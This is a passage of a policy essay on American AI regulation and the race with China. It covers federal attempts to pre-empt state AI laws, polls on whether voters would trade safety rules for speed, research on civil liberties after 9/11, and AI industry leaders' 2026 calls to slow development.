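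The race argument can be true even when a company profits from it, and the small gap between American and Chinese models shows that the competition is real. *America Can Still Lose the AI Race*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, makes the argument without asking for anything that would obviously enrich one company. It argues that China is winning influence by exporting cheap digital technology and releasing open models, while the United States has antagonised its allies. Its recommendations include clearer export rules, new partnerships and support for American open-source AI. None of these requires weaker privacy law, and supporting open-source AI would make AI more open.

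A person can therefore believe that China might win and still reject a company's request. Companies draw opposite conclusions from the rivalry. Anthropic argues that selling advanced chips to China endangers the American lead, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, argues that America wins by selling its technology to the world. The two policies cannot both be right, and each suits the company that recommends it. Choosing between them requires evidence about the effects of each, like the research on what the GDPR cost European firms.

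### The attempt to suspend state AI laws

Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, told Transformer, "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." Congress tested this claim in 2025, when the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing many of their AI laws for ten years. Overriding state law with federal law in this way is called pre-emption.

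The United States has no general federal privacy law, so a ban on state rules threatened some of the main protections people had. About twenty states had passed general privacy laws, most of which let people refuse automated profiling that leads to important decisions, such as whether they get a loan. The House text covered "automated decision systems" as well as AI models, so it could have blocked that right. It also threatened California's new law on disclosing training data and a Tennessee law against using AI to imitate people's voices. The effect on an Illinois law on face scans and fingerprints was less clear, because that law applies whether or not a company uses AI.

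Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, led the Senate effort to limit state regulation of AI and presented it as necessary to compete with China. His version made some federal broadband money conditional on states' compliance. Republican governors objected to losing their power to regulate. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to protect her state's law, briefly agreed with Cruz on a five-year version with exceptions, then withdrew her support. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the whole provision.

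That result exaggerates the opposition. Cruz himself voted to remove the provision once it was clear he had lost, and other senators who liked the idea probably did the same. But the defeat shows that the argument about competing with China could not overcome concern for children, musicians and states' rights, even in a Republican-controlled Congress. Cruz continued to argue that beating China should come before regulation, according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025).

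President Trump then tried to achieve part of the same result without Congress. In December 2025, after legislators had also kept pre-emption out of the annual defence bill, he signed an executive order that described AI as a race with adversaries for supremacy. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. States with listed laws could lose some broadband funding. The order could discourage states from passing AI laws but could not repeal them. OpenAI had acknowledged in a footnote to its March submission that overriding state laws would take an act of Congress.

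Supporters of pre-emption offered more in return in 2026. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a House draft that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would also require audits of the leading AI companies twice a year. Unions and consumer advocates opposed it, and House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

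The House draft is narrower than the 2025 proposal. It would bar states only from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. On a plain reading, a state could still regulate how a bank or landlord uses AI to judge people. California's law on training data looks more vulnerable because it applies to developers.

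*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would also override state AI laws, but would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. By then Congress had debated pre-emption for well over a year without enacting it. The main proposals had changed from suspending state rules with little in their place to replacing them with federal rules, which suggests that rivalry with China was not a sufficient argument by itself.

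### What voters say when pollsters ask about the trade

In 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project asked a nationally representative sample of American adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant reducing those rules. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80 per cent chose the rules, 9 per cent chose speed and 11 per cent were unsure. Among Republicans, 79 per cent chose the rules.

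The Special Competitive Studies Project, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, has warned that the United States is close to losing its technological lead. The group had no obvious interest in finding that voters would accept a slower pace, so this finding is more convincing than it would be from a group that campaigns for regulation.

The people who chose the rules also cared about the race. In the same survey, 79 per cent said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. But the question about rules did not mention China, and it combined safety with data security. Someone may want a company to protect her records from hackers without minding if it trains a model on them. The answers are therefore only indirect evidence about privacy safeguards, and they provide no evidence about open research.

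In April 2026 the polling company Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters whether they preferred stricter AI rules, even if China might take the lead, or keeping the American lead. A majority chose stricter rules, according to Swartz in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. Republicans were less keen on the rules than Democrats, but more Republicans supported them than opposed them. In the company's March 2025 poll of 2,299 voters, a majority also supported rules that would make American companies less competitive globally.

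Gallup and its partner surveyed another 3,152 adults in June 2026. Their summary gives no new figure on whether people accept the trade, but Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) reports that trust in AI remained low even as more people used it.

Most voters also want states to keep some power over AI. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters that June, only 16 per cent wanted to bar states from regulating it. Half would let states act until Congress passed a law, and another 20 per cent would let them continue indefinitely. Even among Republicans, only 20 per cent supported a bar. The institute campaigns on AI safety and recruited people through online panels that anyone could join, so its exact figures need some caution, but these limitations probably don't explain such a large margin.

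In a poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative group, support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points after people considered the possibility of China becoming the world leader, but it was still only 33 per cent.

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 36 per cent of 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026 said China was more advanced in AI, while only 12 per cent said the United States was. Only 43 per cent called American leadership extremely or very important, with the share ranging from 26 per cent of those under 30 to 56 per cent of people aged 65 and over. Older voters were also the most worried about AI in the AI Policy Institute's survey, so the people who most want the United States to lead may also want the most caution.

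*People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026) reports that people in several countries allied with the United States increasingly regard China as the leader as well. This does not show whether they would give up privacy to catch up. A European who sees both leading countries as foreign may view the trade quite differently from an American.

### Would a crisis change their minds?

Opinions that people give pollsters in calm times may change after an attack. In *Civil Liberties vs. Security* (2004), the political scientists Darren Davis and Brian Silver used a national survey that they began about two months after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They found that the more threatened people felt, the more willing they were to give up civil liberties for security. Liberals were usually more protective of those liberties than conservatives, but the difference was smaller among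 people who felt a serious threat.

People with little trust in the government were less willing to make the trade, however threatened they felt. African Americans were much less willing than white Americans, which Davis and Silver connected to the group's long struggle for rights and distrust of the authorities. Democratic support for Section 702 likewise depended partly on who would use its powers.

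Americans became less willing to give up liberties over time. Just after the attacks, 55 per cent told Pew that ordinary people would have to give up some civil liberties to curb terrorism. Ten years later, 40 per cent thought so. But laws can outlast the fear that produced them, as the phone records programme did.

The AI race has not yet produced a comparable shock. Vigers and Lall report in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* that 87 per cent of Americans in Gallup's 2025 survey thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States. Most people still wanted to keep the rules, perhaps because an attack they expect frightens them less than one they have seen. If a Chinese agency used AI to shut down American hospitals, support for surveillance would probably rise quickly, and support for publishing research on AI's hacking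 abilities might fall just as fast. Expiry dates would be especially useful in laws passed at such a time.

### When company leaders ask to slow down

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for AI companies to slow down. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call, according to *AI leaders beg*, a December Axios report. In a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed laws on outside testing, government power to block risky training and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor. He still opposed a general pause.

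These requests weaken the claim that any delay would let China win, since they come from people who know how close the competition is and whose companies would have to wait. They are also popular. In July, YouGov found that 63 per cent of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2 per cent thought too slowly. Even among Republicans, 56 per cent said too quickly.

David Sacks dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that the largest companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competition. That is possible, because outside tests and long waits would be harder on a start-up than on a large company. So company leaders may benefit from asking for a slower pace as well as a faster one.

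Amodei still sees AI development as a race. A single wait of 60 to 90 days could use up most of America's lead of about three months if Chinese companies did not wait too. This helps explain why Anthropic also wants tighter limits on China's access to chips.

A slower pace would not necessarily protect privacy or openness. Amodei's main proposals concern testing and training. Wanting a slower pace can also be a reason to publish less, as Anthropic's redactions of METR's evidence suggest.

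Some of the industry's political spending has not matched its leaders' change of tone. In August 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a campaign group that raised more than $100 million. According to Transformer, it was set up to support candidates who favour AI development and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".
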